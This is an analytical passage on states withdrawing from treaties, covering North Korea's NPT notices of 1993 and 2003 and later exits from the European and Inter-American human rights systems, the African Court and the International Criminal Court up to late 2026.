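Ahlström, in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, compares the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty with North Korea's from the NPT. He notes that the United States left because its plans would have violated the treaty, whereas North Korea had already violated the NPT when it left. He finds neither government's reasons persuasive and concludes that the duty to give reasons restrained neither. He also wrote that neither had suffered for leaving, which he feared would make later withdrawals easier. His claim that the United States had not suffered overlooks START II, an arms reduction treaty that Russia's parliament had approved only on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. Bunn and Timerbaev say that the American withdrawal ended START II.

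Two departures cannot show how well the duty to state reasons deters withdrawal, because the record does not include governments that stayed because they lacked a respectable reason to leave. The duty is probably a weak deterrent for a government that has already decided to leave, since almost any government can say its security is in danger.

The statement may be more useful to the countries that remain. Nielsen and Simpson think it makes a bad case for leaving easier to see and lets other governments respond faster and in more detail. If a state names a threat, the others can use the three-month notice period to offer to reduce it. Shaker saw the Security Council as a suitable place to deal with the departing state's security worries. The statement also gives the Council evidence if it later has to decide whether the withdrawal threatens peace, and it makes a pretext easier to expose if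 the state's conduct does not match its words.

A list of specific grounds, like the one the Americans and British wanted in 1962, would have made false reasons easier to detect, because other countries can often check whether a nuclear explosion has taken place. But it would also have kept a state bound to the treaty when it faced a danger the drafters had not foreseen. For example, West Germany and Italy could not have used a list of forbidden explosions to justify withdrawing if NATO had collapsed.

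## North Korea's notices of 1993 and 2003

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and it has done so twice. It gave notice in March 1993 but suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it declared that it needed to wait only the one remaining day of that notice period. Governments still disagree about whether it has left.

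### The missing plutonium and the first notice

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply it with nuclear power reactors. It had 18 months to conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA but did not sign one until January 1992. KCNA (2003), the state news agency, blamed the delay on American nuclear threats and the nuclear weapons the United States had kept in South Korea.

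IAEA inspectors visited North Korea six times between May 1992 and February 1993. The government had told them that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. To check this, the inspectors collected residues from the sealed boxes in which technicians handle plutonium, as Peh and Park (2026) explain in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a sample shows how long ago someone purified the plutonium. The samples pointed to three operations between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated the true amount at 7 to 14 kilograms, roughly enough for one or two bombs.

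Waste from these operations would have shown the total more precisely, so the IAEA asked to visit two waste sites, but North Korea refused. In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded a special inspection, which can cover sites a state has not declared, and on 12 March North Korea gave notice under Article X. Time's *Inspection Lockout* pointed out that leaving the treaty would remove the legal basis for the inspection.

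North Korea gave two reasons in its notice. One was Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise that had resumed after a year's break. The other was the IAEA's demand for inspection, which North Korea said rested on intelligence fabricated by the United States. Neither reason was strong. Team Spirit had taken place many times before, and Bunn and Timerbaev note that it did not involve nuclear weapons. American satellite pictures had helped identify the waste sites, but the evidence of undeclared plutonium came from North Korea's own equipment. If a demand for inspection counted as an extraordinary event, any state that inspectors caught cheating would have a reason to leave.

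The treaty's three depositaries, Russia, Britain and the United States, replied on 1 April. Their ambassadors, Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar (1993), circulated the joint statement in *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*. The three governments questioned whether North Korea's reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter, but they did not call the notice invalid. They urged North Korea to retract its announcement and reminded it that its obligations remained in force.

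Later that month the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its inspection agreement and referred the case to the UN Security Council. According to Bunn and Rhinelander, four of the five permanent members and most of the other Council members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons. China objected, so the resolution the Council passed in May only called on North Korea to admit inspectors. North Korea let technicians replace tapes and batteries in the monitoring equipment that month but kept the disputed sites closed.

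Article X gave the other members three months' warning and a clear legal basis for insisting on inspections in the meantime. It also gave North Korea a deadline to bargain with. Peh and Park think North Korea wanted to create a crisis that would bring the United States into direct talks, which began before the three months ran out.

### A notice on hold

The American and North Korean governments issued a joint statement on 11 June 1993, when only one day of the notice period was left. The United States promised not to use or threaten force, including nuclear weapons, against North Korea. North Korea suspended its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. *Reprieve but not a pardon*, an article in *Arms Control Today*, welcomed the deal because it bought time, though it did not solve the problem.

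North Korea then claimed a "unique status", partly inside the treaty and partly outside. In its view, the inspection agreement was in effect suspended, and the country had to admit inspectors only to maintain monitoring, not to carry out full inspections. KCNA quotes Thomas Hubbard, an American official, as expressing "understanding" of this status in December 1993. The IAEA's members rejected this claim. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) records that Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's head, called the status "legally untenable". The UN Security Council (1994) also treated the inspection agreement as binding when it called on North Korea that March to let inspectors finish their work.

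In June 1994 North Korea left the IAEA, which, as Kirgis notes, did not end its NPT membership or its inspection agreement. While the United States was preparing for a possible attack on the reactor, former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and reported that North Korea was willing to negotiate. His visit led to the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea had suspended its withdrawal notice a year before the visit, although Bunn and Rhinelander credit the visit with the suspension.

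Under this agreement, North Korea froze its reactor, its fuel plants and two larger reactors under construction, and the IAEA monitored the freeze. The United States promised to arrange the supply of two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making weapons material, and to provide 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was finished. It also promised formal assurances against the use of nuclear weapons. North Korea did not have to comply fully with its inspection agreement until a significant part of the reactor project was complete.

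du Preez and Potter (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, list another of its promises, which was to remain a party to the treaty. That fits badly with the idea of a withdrawal that was merely on hold. KCNA nevertheless wrote in 2003 that if the reactors had arrived on time, North Korea "would have returned to the treaty", as though it had already left.

The first notice brought North Korea direct talks, fuel and a promise of reactors. In return, North Korea froze its known plutonium production for eight years. The notice period helped both sides reach this outcome, but nobody made North Korea cancel the notice.

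### The collapse of 2002

The reactor project soon fell behind. The two sides signed the supply contract almost eight months late, and builders did not start pouring concrete for the reactors until August 2002, although the first was due to be finished in 2003. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea over a suspected second route to a bomb, using enriched uranium. The officials reported that North Korea had admitted to the programme, but North Korea denied making any such admission.

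The journalist Paul Kerr, in *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, gives the dates of what followed. On 14 November the American-led consortium in charge of the reactors announced it would suspend fuel oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea said it would restart its frozen plants. Between 22 and 24 December it cut the IAEA's seals and disrupted the agency's cameras, and on 31 December the last inspectors left on its orders. Pollack (2003) concludes that by the end of the year both countries had abandoned their commitments.

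On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal. KCNA's *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal* (2003) gives the government's reasons, including President Bush's description of the country as part of an "axis of evil", the halt in fuel oil deliveries, and an alleged American plan for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. The government also said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons". North Korea's UN ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, told reporters that the withdrawal would take effect on 11 January and that his government would treat sanctions as a declaration of war, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2003).

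These reasons were better than those of 1993. A leaked American nuclear policy review had named North Korea as a country against which the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons. This clearly relates to the subject of the NPT. But Paul Kerr points out that the leaked text did not mention pre-emptive nuclear strikes.

### One day or three months

North Korea's withdrawal date depended on counting the notice time that had passed in 1993 and adding one day in 2003. Article X requires three months' notice. From 12 March to 12 June 1993 is 92 days, of which 91 had passed by 11 June. Bunn and Timerbaev put the time passed at 89 days, as if Article X required 90, but one day remained on either count.

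The calculation works only if the notice of 1993 still existed. If North Korea had revoked it, withdrawal would have required a new notice and another three months, until 10 April 2003. If North Korea had only suspended it, the notice period might have resumed where it left off. The NPT has no rule on suspending a notice, and the Vienna Convention mentions only revocation. North Korea could at least argue that it had never promised to cancel the notice, that the United States had agreed to the wording, and that other members had already had nearly three months' warning.

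That warning was almost ten years old. In 2003 the other members needed time to respond to new events, and one day was too short. The 1993 joint statement was also an agreement between two governments, which could not shorten the notice that Article X guarantees to every other party and to the Security Council. Bunn and Timerbaev add that North Korea could revive its old notice only by relying on its reasons from 1993, a military exercise and a dispute over inspectors. Citing new reasons meant giving a new notice, which required three months. North Korea cited new reasons but counted the time already served under the old notice.

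The EU's Court of Justice later closed this gap for Article 50 by ruling in *Wightman* that a revocation must be "unequivocal and unconditional". A suspension for as long as the state considers necessary would fail that test. The ruling does not apply to the NPT, but a similar rule would have made North Korea choose by 12 June 1993 between cancelling its notice and leaving. North Korea could not then have claimed in 2003 that only one day of its notice remained. But the rule might also have pushed it out in 1993, before the Agreed Framework froze its reactor, so the ambiguity had some value at the time.

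Most observers rejected the date of 11 January. Du Preez and Potter reported a general view that the withdrawal would take effect on 10 April, three months after the announcement. Carlson (2003) notes in *The crisis in North Korea* that the treaty bound North Korea until then, and that the IAEA's board referred the country to the Security Council on that basis on 12 February. The board voted 31 to 0, with Russia and Cuba abstaining.

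The Council did little during the notice period. On 19 February it referred the matter to experts. One diplomat told Reuters that "we've never seen a ball like this before". China and Russia opposed a critical statement, and when the Council met behind closed doors on 9 April, the day before the period expired, its president reported only that members had "expressed their concern". North Korea carried out the first of its six nuclear tests in October 2006 and the last in September 2017.

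### Party or former party

The best legal reading is that North Korea left the treaty on 10 April 2003. Its letter of 10 January went to the other parties and the UN Security Council and gave reasons, so it met every requirement of Article X except three months' notice, and the passing of three months arguably cured that defect. Bunn and Timerbaev consider the reasons inadequate, but the clause leaves the departing state to judge them. The main difficulty is that North Korea never accepted that it was giving a fresh notice.

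Governments have avoided settling the question of North Korea's status. The depositaries answered the first notice within three weeks, but they had made no statement about the date of departure by the time the second notice ran out. When the parties met in Geneva at the end of April 2003 to prepare for their next review conference, the chairman, Ambassador Molnár of Hungary, found "diverging views" on the matter. Peace Depot (2024), a Japanese disarmament group, quotes him as saying that he would not open a debate and would keep the country's nameplate "temporarily, in his custody".

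This arrangement spared the parties an awkward decision about whether North Korea had left the treaty. Agreeing that it had would have meant accepting a withdrawal that followed a proven breach and a defective notice, while agreeing that it was still a party could have let it claim its seat at conferences that adopt their conclusions by consensus. Later texts kept both possibilities open. After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, the Security Council demanded in Resolution 1718 that it retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the treaty.

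The membership figures are equally confusing. In 2022 Asia News Network's *NPT members call for North Korea's 'concrete measures' to abandon nukes* gave the treaty 191 members but listed North Korea among five countries outside it. The UN's 193 member states, plus the Holy See and Palestine, which also belong to the NPT, make 195. Subtracting all five countries leaves 190, so the usual total of 191 must include North Korea.

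In May 2026, the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* described North Korea as a state party whose claim of withdrawal the other parties "do not recognize as legally valid". That overstates their agreement, since Molnár found the parties divided and Peh and Park still see no consensus. North Korea's UN ambassador, Kim Song, declared that month that his country "will not be bound by the Non-Proliferation Treaty under any circumstances whatsoever", according to AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026). In practice, North Korea's position resembles the one it holds under the covenant on civil and political rights.

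### Proposals for duties after departure

North Korea's case prompted several governments and experts to propose obligations that would continue after a state left the NPT. Bunn and Rhinelander describe the early plans. In 2004 France argued that a state should remain responsible for breaches it committed as a member. It also wanted the Security Council to be able to stop a former member from using nuclear materials, plants and technology obtained from others while in the treaty, and thought these should go back to the suppliers. Germany proposed that everything a state had gained through membership, including know-how, should stay under IAEA inspection and in peaceful use forever.

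A group of experts organised by Stanford and Princeton universities wanted the Council to declare, before the next case arose, that leaving the treaty and using such facilities for weapons would be a threat to the peace. The Council would also prepare increasingly severe measures in advance. They also wanted all nuclear material and equipment a country had when it left to remain under inspection.

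France's plan to return foreign equipment would have taken little from North Korea, which copied its main reactor from a published British design and probably fuelled it largely with uranium from its own mines. Much of its Soviet help also came before it joined the treaty. The Stanford-Princeton plan applied to goods in a state's possession, not only those from abroad, so it would have covered the reactor and its plutonium, but the Council would have had to agree to enforce it.

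In September 2009 the Security Council adopted some of these ideas in Resolution 1887. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal from the NPT "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to demand the return of their material and equipment if the buyer ended its inspection agreement. The Council did not promise to block a withdrawal or impose sanctions, and its permanent members kept their vetoes.

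The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) brings together many of the same proposals. The group, which despite its name had eleven members, including Australia, Canada and Sweden, asked the 2026 review conference to endorse a set of principles. Withdrawal would not affect obligations that had already arisen, including those on inspections. Anything a state had acquired for peaceful use under the treaty would stay under IAEA safeguards or a substitute arrangement. Other members would try to persuade the departing state to stay, partly by addressing its legitimate security needs. Suppliers would be free to include contract clauses requiring the return or dismantling of equipment.

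The rule on past breaches adds little, because general international law already contains it, as the Vienna Group acknowledges. Continued inspection would change more, since North Korea's inspection agreement lasted only as long as its membership. The contract clauses are the easiest to adopt because a supplier can insist on them without waiting for the Council or every party to the treaty to agree. They work best against a country that depends on imported reactors and fuel, which North Korea did not.

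The review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, so it endorsed none of these principles. It was the third in a row to fail. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, attributes the final breakdown mainly to a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on naming Iran's breaches of its inspection agreement, and Iran would not agree. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to put the text to a decision.

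Even if the Review Conference had agreed on a final document, it would have left out North Korea. The first draft expressed concern about the country's nuclear weapons, but a revision dropped that sentence, and the last version also omitted the paragraph on denuclearizing the Korean peninsula. South Korea's delegate regretted that the text could not convey "even a simple message" on the subject, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

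### Whether other exit terms would have helped

A longer notice period would probably have changed little in 2003. The Security Council had eight weeks to act between the IAEA's referral and 10 April, but opposition from China and Russia stopped it. North Korea's first nuclear test came 42 months after that date. Even a two-year notice period would have ended in January 2005, well before the test.

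In 2003, a longer notice period would also have been of limited use because inspectors had left ten days before the announcement. North Korea had some 8,000 spent fuel rods, from which it could extract plutonium for weapons within months. A year's notice would have kept it legally bound during that time, but nobody could have monitored what it did with the rods. In 1993, the two sides reached their deal on the second-to-last day of the notice period, so a later deadline might only have delayed the deal. A rule that any interrupted notice must restart from the beginning would have been more useful than extra months. Without that rule, a state could suspend even a twelve-month notice just before it expired, then claim years later that only a day remained.

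Without a withdrawal clause, North Korea would have had a weaker legal case for leaving under the Vienna Convention's default rule, and its inspection agreement would have stayed in force as long as it remained a party. But it would probably have built its weapons anyway, since it expelled the inspectors while it was still a party and tried to leave the civil rights covenant, which has no such clause. Other states might have had less warning, because a government with no lawful way out has less reason to announce that it is leaving. In 1993, North Korea's notice set the deadline that led to the first deal.

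Peh and Park argue that the treaty worked in North Korea because inspectors exposed the hidden plutonium, even though they could not stop the weapons programme. That success depended on North Korea being a member. It joined to get Soviet reactors and might have joined even without a right to leave, but countries such as West Germany and Italy, which feared losing NATO, might not have joined without that right.

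## Leaving international courts and human rights bodies

Governments leave human rights courts while those courts are examining their conduct, much as North Korea gave notice under the NPT while inspectors were asking about hidden plutonium. North Korea's exit mainly endangered other countries, but leaving a human rights court usually hurts the government's own people most, because they can no longer complain to an outside judge about what it does next. They also have no part in the procedure, since a withdrawal clause requires only a letter from the government to an international official.

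The usual restraints on withdrawal work poorly for human rights treaties. When a country leaves a trade treaty, its partners lose sales and can raise their own tariffs in return. The other members of a human rights treaty lose little directly if a government leaves and tortures prisoners, and they cannot sensibly retaliate by mistreating their own prisoners. Six months' notice may help the remaining members of an arms treaty, but a prisoner can do little with it except file a complaint about past abuse. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no withdrawal clause, but most treaties that set up human rights courts let governments leave.

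### Greece, Russia and Britain

The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. People can take complaints against these countries to a court in Strasbourg. Under Article 58, a state that has been a party for five years may leave on six months' notice, but it remains answerable for anything it did before the exit took effect. A state that stops being a member of the Council of Europe also stops being a party to the convention, on the same terms.

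Army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967. That September, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case before the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before they could reach the court. In November 1969 the Commission concluded that no emergency had justified the suspension of rights and that the Greek security police practised torture. On 12 December, as the other governments met to vote on suspending Greece from the Council of Europe, the Greek foreign minister announced that his country was leaving the organisation and the European Convention on Human Rights.

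Greece avoided the vote, but the other governments still endorsed the Commission's report in April 1970, during the notice period. The three Scandinavian countries also brought a second case in that period. For the next four years Greeks had no access to the human rights bodies in Strasbourg. The dictatorship fell in July 1974, and Greece rejoined that November.

On 15 March 2022, less than three weeks after invading Ukraine, Russia told the Council of Europe that it was leaving. Under the organisation's rules it would have remained a member until the end of the year, but the other governments expelled it the next day. The Strasbourg court then decided that Russia would remain a party to the convention for six months, until 16 September 2022, and that the court could hear complaints about anything Russia did up to that date.

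About 17,000 complaints against Russia, roughly a quarter of the court's caseload, were pending when Russia was expelled. The court has continued to decide them without Russia's participation. In July 2025 it found Russia responsible for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down a Malaysian airliner in 2014. These judgments establish facts and legal responsibility but have brought the victims little else, because Russia passed a law in June 2022 refusing to carry out any judgment issued after 15 March. The expulsion punished the Russian government for attacking Ukraine, but it also deprived Russians of an outside court that they had used more than almost anyone else.

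Britain has not given notice to leave the European Convention on Human Rights, but two of its main parties want it to. The issue became prominent in June 2022, when a Strasbourg judge's interim order helped stop the first flight taking asylum seekers to Rwanda. Reform UK promises to leave, and the Conservatives adopted the same policy in October 2025. In November 2026 the Conservative Party was asking its MPs to sign a pledge to support leaving, according to PoliticsHome's *Tory MPs Told To Sign Pledge Supporting Leaving The ECHR* (2026).

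The Labour government wants to change how judges apply the convention without leaving it. In a House of Lords answer in UK Parliament's *European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), the government relies on the Chișinău Declaration, which the member states agreed by consensus on 15 May 2026. The declaration sets out how those states think the convention, particularly its ban on inhuman treatment and its protection of family life, should apply to illegal migration and the deportation of foreign offenders. It does not amend the convention, so its effect depends on whether the judges in Strasbourg follow it.

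Leaving the European Convention on Human Rights would also affect Britain's other agreements. The 1998 Good Friday Agreement commits Britain to letting people in Northern Ireland enforce convention rights in the courts. The part of Britain's 2020 trade agreement with the EU that covers police cooperation would end. British voters would have a say in leaving, unlike Greeks in 1969, but the disputed cases are often brought by people who cannot vote, including asylum seekers, foreign offenders and most convicted prisoners.

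### The Inter-American system

Article 78 of the American Convention on Human Rights lets a state leave after five years as a party, on one year's notice. The state remains responsible for violations it committed before the withdrawal took effect. A commission in Washington screens complaints, and a court in Costa Rica can rule on them if the state has separately accepted its jurisdiction.

Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights over the death penalty. In 1993 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for several Caribbean countries, ruled that executing a prisoner after more than five years on death row would normally be inhuman. Time spent on complaints to international bodies counted toward the five years. Trinidad asked the Inter-American Commission to guarantee quick decisions and, when it could not get that guarantee, gave notice of withdrawal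 on 26 May 1998.

Trinidad hanged nine men within two weeks of the exit taking effect. The Inter-American Court had ordered it to keep one of them, Joey Ramiah, alive while his complaint was pending. In 2002 the court ruled against Trinidad in the cases of Ramiah and 31 other prisoners, all of which had begun before the exit. It held that a mandatory death sentence for murder violated the convention. Trinidad kept the mandatory sentence but has executed nobody since July 1999, largely because the London judges' five-year limit, which had started the dispute, still applied after the exit.

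Peru tried to leave the Inter-American Court of Human Rights while remaining in the American Convention on Human Rights. In May 1999 the court ordered a new trial for four Chileans whom a military tribunal of anonymous judges had convicted of treason. Alberto Fujimori's government responded in July by withdrawing its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, with immediate effect. In September the court rejected the withdrawal, reasoning that a state that has accepted its jurisdiction can end it only by leaving the whole convention, on a year's notice. Peru ignored the ruling until Fujimori fell in November 2000. The new government restored relations with the court within about two months.

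Venezuela followed the proper procedure, giving notice of withdrawal in September 2012 and leaving a year later. Hugo Chávez's government had lost a series of cases, including one over its ban on the opposition politician Leopoldo López standing for office. In 2019 the opposition-led National Assembly, which many countries then recognised as Venezuela's legitimate authority, sent the Organization of American States a new ratification, claiming that it cancelled the exit retroactively. Nicolás Maduro's government, which controlled the police and prisons, did not accept it.

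### The African Court and individual petitions

Individuals and most campaign groups can petition the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights directly only if their government has joined the court and also made a declaration under Article 34(6) of the court's protocol. About a dozen governments have made this declaration, and five have since withdrawn it.

In February 2016, Rwanda became the first state to cancel its declaration allowing individuals and NGOs to bring cases against it directly before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. The court was soon due to hear a case brought by the imprisoned opposition leader Victoire Ingabire. The court's protocol has no rule on cancelling a declaration. The court decided that a government may cancel its declaration because it made it voluntarily, but that it must give one year's notice and that pending cases continue. It based the notice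 period partly on the Vienna Convention's default rule. The African judges accepted the kind of partial exit that the Inter-American judges had refused Peru, partly because the American Convention has a withdrawal clause that a partial exit would evade, while the African protocol has none.

Tanzania, which had faced more cases than any other country, withdrew its declaration in November 2019. Benin followed in March 2020 and Côte d'Ivoire in April, a week after the court ordered it to suspend an arrest warrant against Guillaume Soro, a former prime minister who planned to run for president. Tunisia gave notice in March 2025. All five states still belong to the court and can help choose its judges, but their citizens can reach it only if the African Commission, another state or an African intergovernmental organisation brings a case.

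### Article 127 of the Rome Statute

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression when national courts are unwilling or unable to do so. A president who decides whether a country stays in the ICC may therefore be one of its suspects. Article 127 of the Rome Statute, the withdrawal clause, addresses this conflict of interest by limiting the effect of withdrawal.

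A state leaves the International Criminal Court by writing to the UN Secretary-General. A speech or a joint declaration has no legal effect. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced their "immediate" withdrawal in September 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger withdraw from ICC's Rome Statute* (2025). Campaign groups pointed out in FIDH's *Sahel states’ International Criminal Court withdrawal* (2025) that an immediate withdrawal was impossible. Amnesty International (2026) dates the three states' formal notices to between 18 and 24 June 2026, nine months after the announcement.

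Withdrawal from the ICC takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives the state's letter, unless the state chooses a later date. Until then the state has all the duties of a member, including the duty to arrest suspects. After that date the court can no longer rely on the state's membership to try crimes committed on its territory or by its citizens. The court may still have jurisdiction if part of the crime took place in another member state or if the Security Council refers the situation to it.

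Article 127 also requires the state to pay any contributions it owes and to keep cooperating with investigations and proceedings that began before it left. Its exit does not affect the court's "continued consideration of any matter" already under consideration by then.

Burundi was the first state to test the deadline. In April 2016, the ICC prosecutor began a preliminary examination of whether killings and disappearances there justified a formal investigation. Burundi gave notice of withdrawal that October. The judges authorised an investigation on 25 October 2017, two days before the withdrawal took effect, so Burundi still had a duty to cooperate. It refused, and the investigation led to no public arrest warrant in the following eight years.

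### Rodrigo Duterte's case

In the Philippines, the prosecutor missed that deadline. Police and unidentified gunmen had killed thousands of people in the campaign against drugs that Rodrigo Duterte launched after becoming president in 2016. The prosecutor opened a preliminary examination on 8 February 2018. Five weeks later Duterte announced that the country would leave the ICC, and the withdrawal took effect on 17 March 2019. The judges authorised a formal investigation only in September 2021. They limited it to killings before the withdrawal took effect and held that the court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the Philippines was a member.

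The argument against jurisdiction rests on Article 12, under which the court may act if the state concerned or the suspect's home state "are Parties" to the statute. The Philippines was no longer a party when the judges authorised the investigation. In July 2023 an appeals panel rejected the government's objection by three to two, but the majority found that the jurisdiction question was not properly before it. The two dissenting judges thought the court had lost jurisdiction because a preliminary examination was too informal to count as a matter under the court's consideration.

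In October 2025 a panel of judges rejected Duterte's own challenge. The judges held that the preliminary examination was a matter already under consideration, so Article 127 preserved the court's power to continue. They added that a state may leave but may not use its exit to shield people from justice for crimes the court is already considering.

The dissenting judges have a reasonable argument from the wording of Article 12, but their reading would make the statute easy to evade. Investigations of state violence usually take more than a year, so a government could order killings, give notice of withdrawal and leave the court's jurisdiction before prosecutors had enough evidence. The October 2025 ruling prevents this only if the ICC prosecutor begins an examination before the withdrawal takes effect. The prosecutor can do so during the year's notice without a judge's approval. Lawyers can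 still dispute whether the court could act on crimes committed while a state was a member if nobody had examined them before it left.

Duterte was taken into custody because of a change in Philippine politics, not because the ICC had jurisdiction. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., at first refused to cooperate with the court, but the alliance between their families collapsed. Philippine police arrested Duterte in Manila on 11 March 2025 on a warrant passed on by Interpol, and he was in the court's custody the next day. The judges unanimously confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity on 23 April 2026 and later found him fit for trial, according to the International Criminal Court's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026).

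Duterte's trial opened on 30 November 2026, and he pleaded not guilty (*Duterte rejects crimes against humanity charges at landmark ICC trial*, 2026). The next day his lawyer, Peter Haynes, argued that the case belonged in a Philippine court, whose jurisdiction the ICC had "supplanted" (CNA, *Duterte's lawyer tells ICC his case should be tossed out*, 2026). The Philippine lawyer Carlos Serapio thinks a transfer is unlikely because the ICC has already upheld its jurisdiction (Magadia, *ICC won't give up Duterte case*, 2026).

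Burundi and the Philippines both withdrew under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, which left them with the same obligations and allowed both cases to continue. Only the Philippines later had a government willing to hand over the suspect.

### The other notices to the ICC

South Africa's dispute began in June 2015, when it let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, attend a summit and leave despite an ICC warrant for genocide. South African courts held that the government should have arrested him, and in October 2016 the government gave notice of withdrawal. Gambia, under Yahya Jammeh, followed three weeks later and accused the ICC of persecuting Africans. Both countries revoked their notices within months.

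Hungary announced its withdrawal from the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 3 April 2025, the day Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, arrived in Budapest despite an ICC warrant for his arrest. The withdrawal was due to take effect on 2 June 2026, according to the Assembly of States Parties, the ICC's governing body. Viktor Orbán's government lost the election of 12 April 2026, and the new government revoked the notice. Sereg (2026) points out in *Netanjahut és Putyint is letartóztathatják hazánkban, ha teljes jogú tagok maradunk* that Hungary could now have to arrest Netanyahu or Vladimir Putin if either visited.

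In July 2026 the United States began pressing the ICC's members to leave. It wants to prevent prosecutions of Americans and Israelis and has threatened to cut aid to countries that support the court, according to the Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Wave of Withdrawals and New US Campaign Threaten Victims’ Access to Justice* (2026). Venezuela, where the ICC had been investigating alleged crimes by the security forces, announced its exit on 24 July. Chad followed on 27 July. Its foreign minister said an American official had phoned four days earlier and asked Chad to reconsider its membership, according to Quell's *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026).

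Nauru, now called Naoero, and Tajikistan have since also given notice. The ICC had criticised Tajikistan in March 2026 for failing to arrest Putin during a visit. The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026) counts 125 members, including the seven that are leaving.

| State | Notice given | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
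| Burundi | October 2016 | Left in October 2017 |
| South Africa | October 2016 | Member; revoked its notice in March 2017 |
| Gambia | November 2016 | Member; revoked its notice in February 2017 |
| Philippines | March 2018 | Left in March 2019 |
| Hungary | June 2025 | Member; revoked its notice in 2026 |
| Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger | June 2026 | Members until June 2027 |
| Venezuela | July 2026 | Member until July 2027 |
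| Chad, Nauru | Second half of 2026 | Members until the second half of 2027 |
| Tajikistan | November 2026 | Member until November 2027 |

### The case against the courts

The most common complaint about the ICC is that it prosecutes the weak. Niger told the UN in a letter that others had "misused and exploited" the court, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Straits Times' *Chad joins growing list of countries to withdraw from ICC* (2026) reports that Chad called the court's work "limited and uneven" and too focused on Africa. The court's record gives the complaint some support. Until 2016 all its investigations concerned African countries, and until 2022 so did all its public charges. The United States, Russia and China are not members of the court, but as permanent members of the Security Council they can help refer other non-members to it and veto any referral of themselves or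 their allies.

The ICC's defenders reply that African governments requested many of these investigations. Uganda, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Central African Republic and Mali referred crimes on their own territory. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court adds that prosecutors now work in Ukraine, Palestine, Myanmar and elsewhere, and have sought warrants against Russian and Israeli leaders. This answers the charge of bias against Africa better than the charge that the court treats powerful states differently, because Putin and Netanyahu remain free while Duterte is detained.

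Selective justice is also a doubtful explanation for the three Sahel exits. The ICC has been investigating in Mali since 2013 and has convicted two people, both members of Islamist armed groups that had fought the state (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Human Rights Watch also accuses government forces in all three countries of mass killings of civilians. The military rulers therefore had a personal reason to leave before prosecutors turned to the army, though the ICC had not publicly charged any of them.

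A different objection is that judges extend treaties beyond what states agreed to. The Strasbourg court treats its convention as a "living instrument" whose meaning changes with social standards. In 2005 it confirmed that its interim orders are binding, although the convention does not expressly give it that power. One such order stopped the Rwanda flight. Governments have few ways to reverse such rulings. Every party must ratify a change to the European convention, and seven-eighths of members must ratify most amendments to the Rome Statute. Voters cannot remove the judges either. On this argument, the possibility of withdrawal gives courts and their supporters a reason to take complaints seriously.

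Some evidence suggests that member states make concessions under pressure. After years of British anger over a ruling on prisoners' right to vote, European governments added a reference to national discretion to the preamble of the European Convention on Human Rights, which took effect in 2021. In 2013 Kenya's parliament voted to leave the ICC while the president, Uhuru Kenyatta, and his deputy were both facing charges there. That November the ICC's member states changed the court's rules so that defendants holding high public office could ask to miss much of their trials.

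The Kenyan case also shows the problem with this kind of accountability, because the concession went to the accused rather than to the relatives of people killed in the violence after the 2007 election. A right to leave makes a court answerable to governments, which are often the defendants in these cases. The argument for a right to leave is stronger for a democracy that objects to a line of rulings after public debate, as in Britain, than for a ruler under investigation, but withdrawal clauses apply equally to both.

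### What leads to exits and what reverses them

Most withdrawals from courts follow a judgment, an investigation or a dispute over an arrest, as those of Greece, Trinidad, Peru, Rwanda, Côte d'Ivoire, Burundi and the Philippines did, among others. Chad is an exception, since no ICC case against its leaders preceded its notice, and American pressure explains the timing better. But adverse rulings rarely lead to withdrawal. The Strasbourg court has delivered more than 20,000 judgments, most of them against the state, and only Greece and Russia have left its convention.

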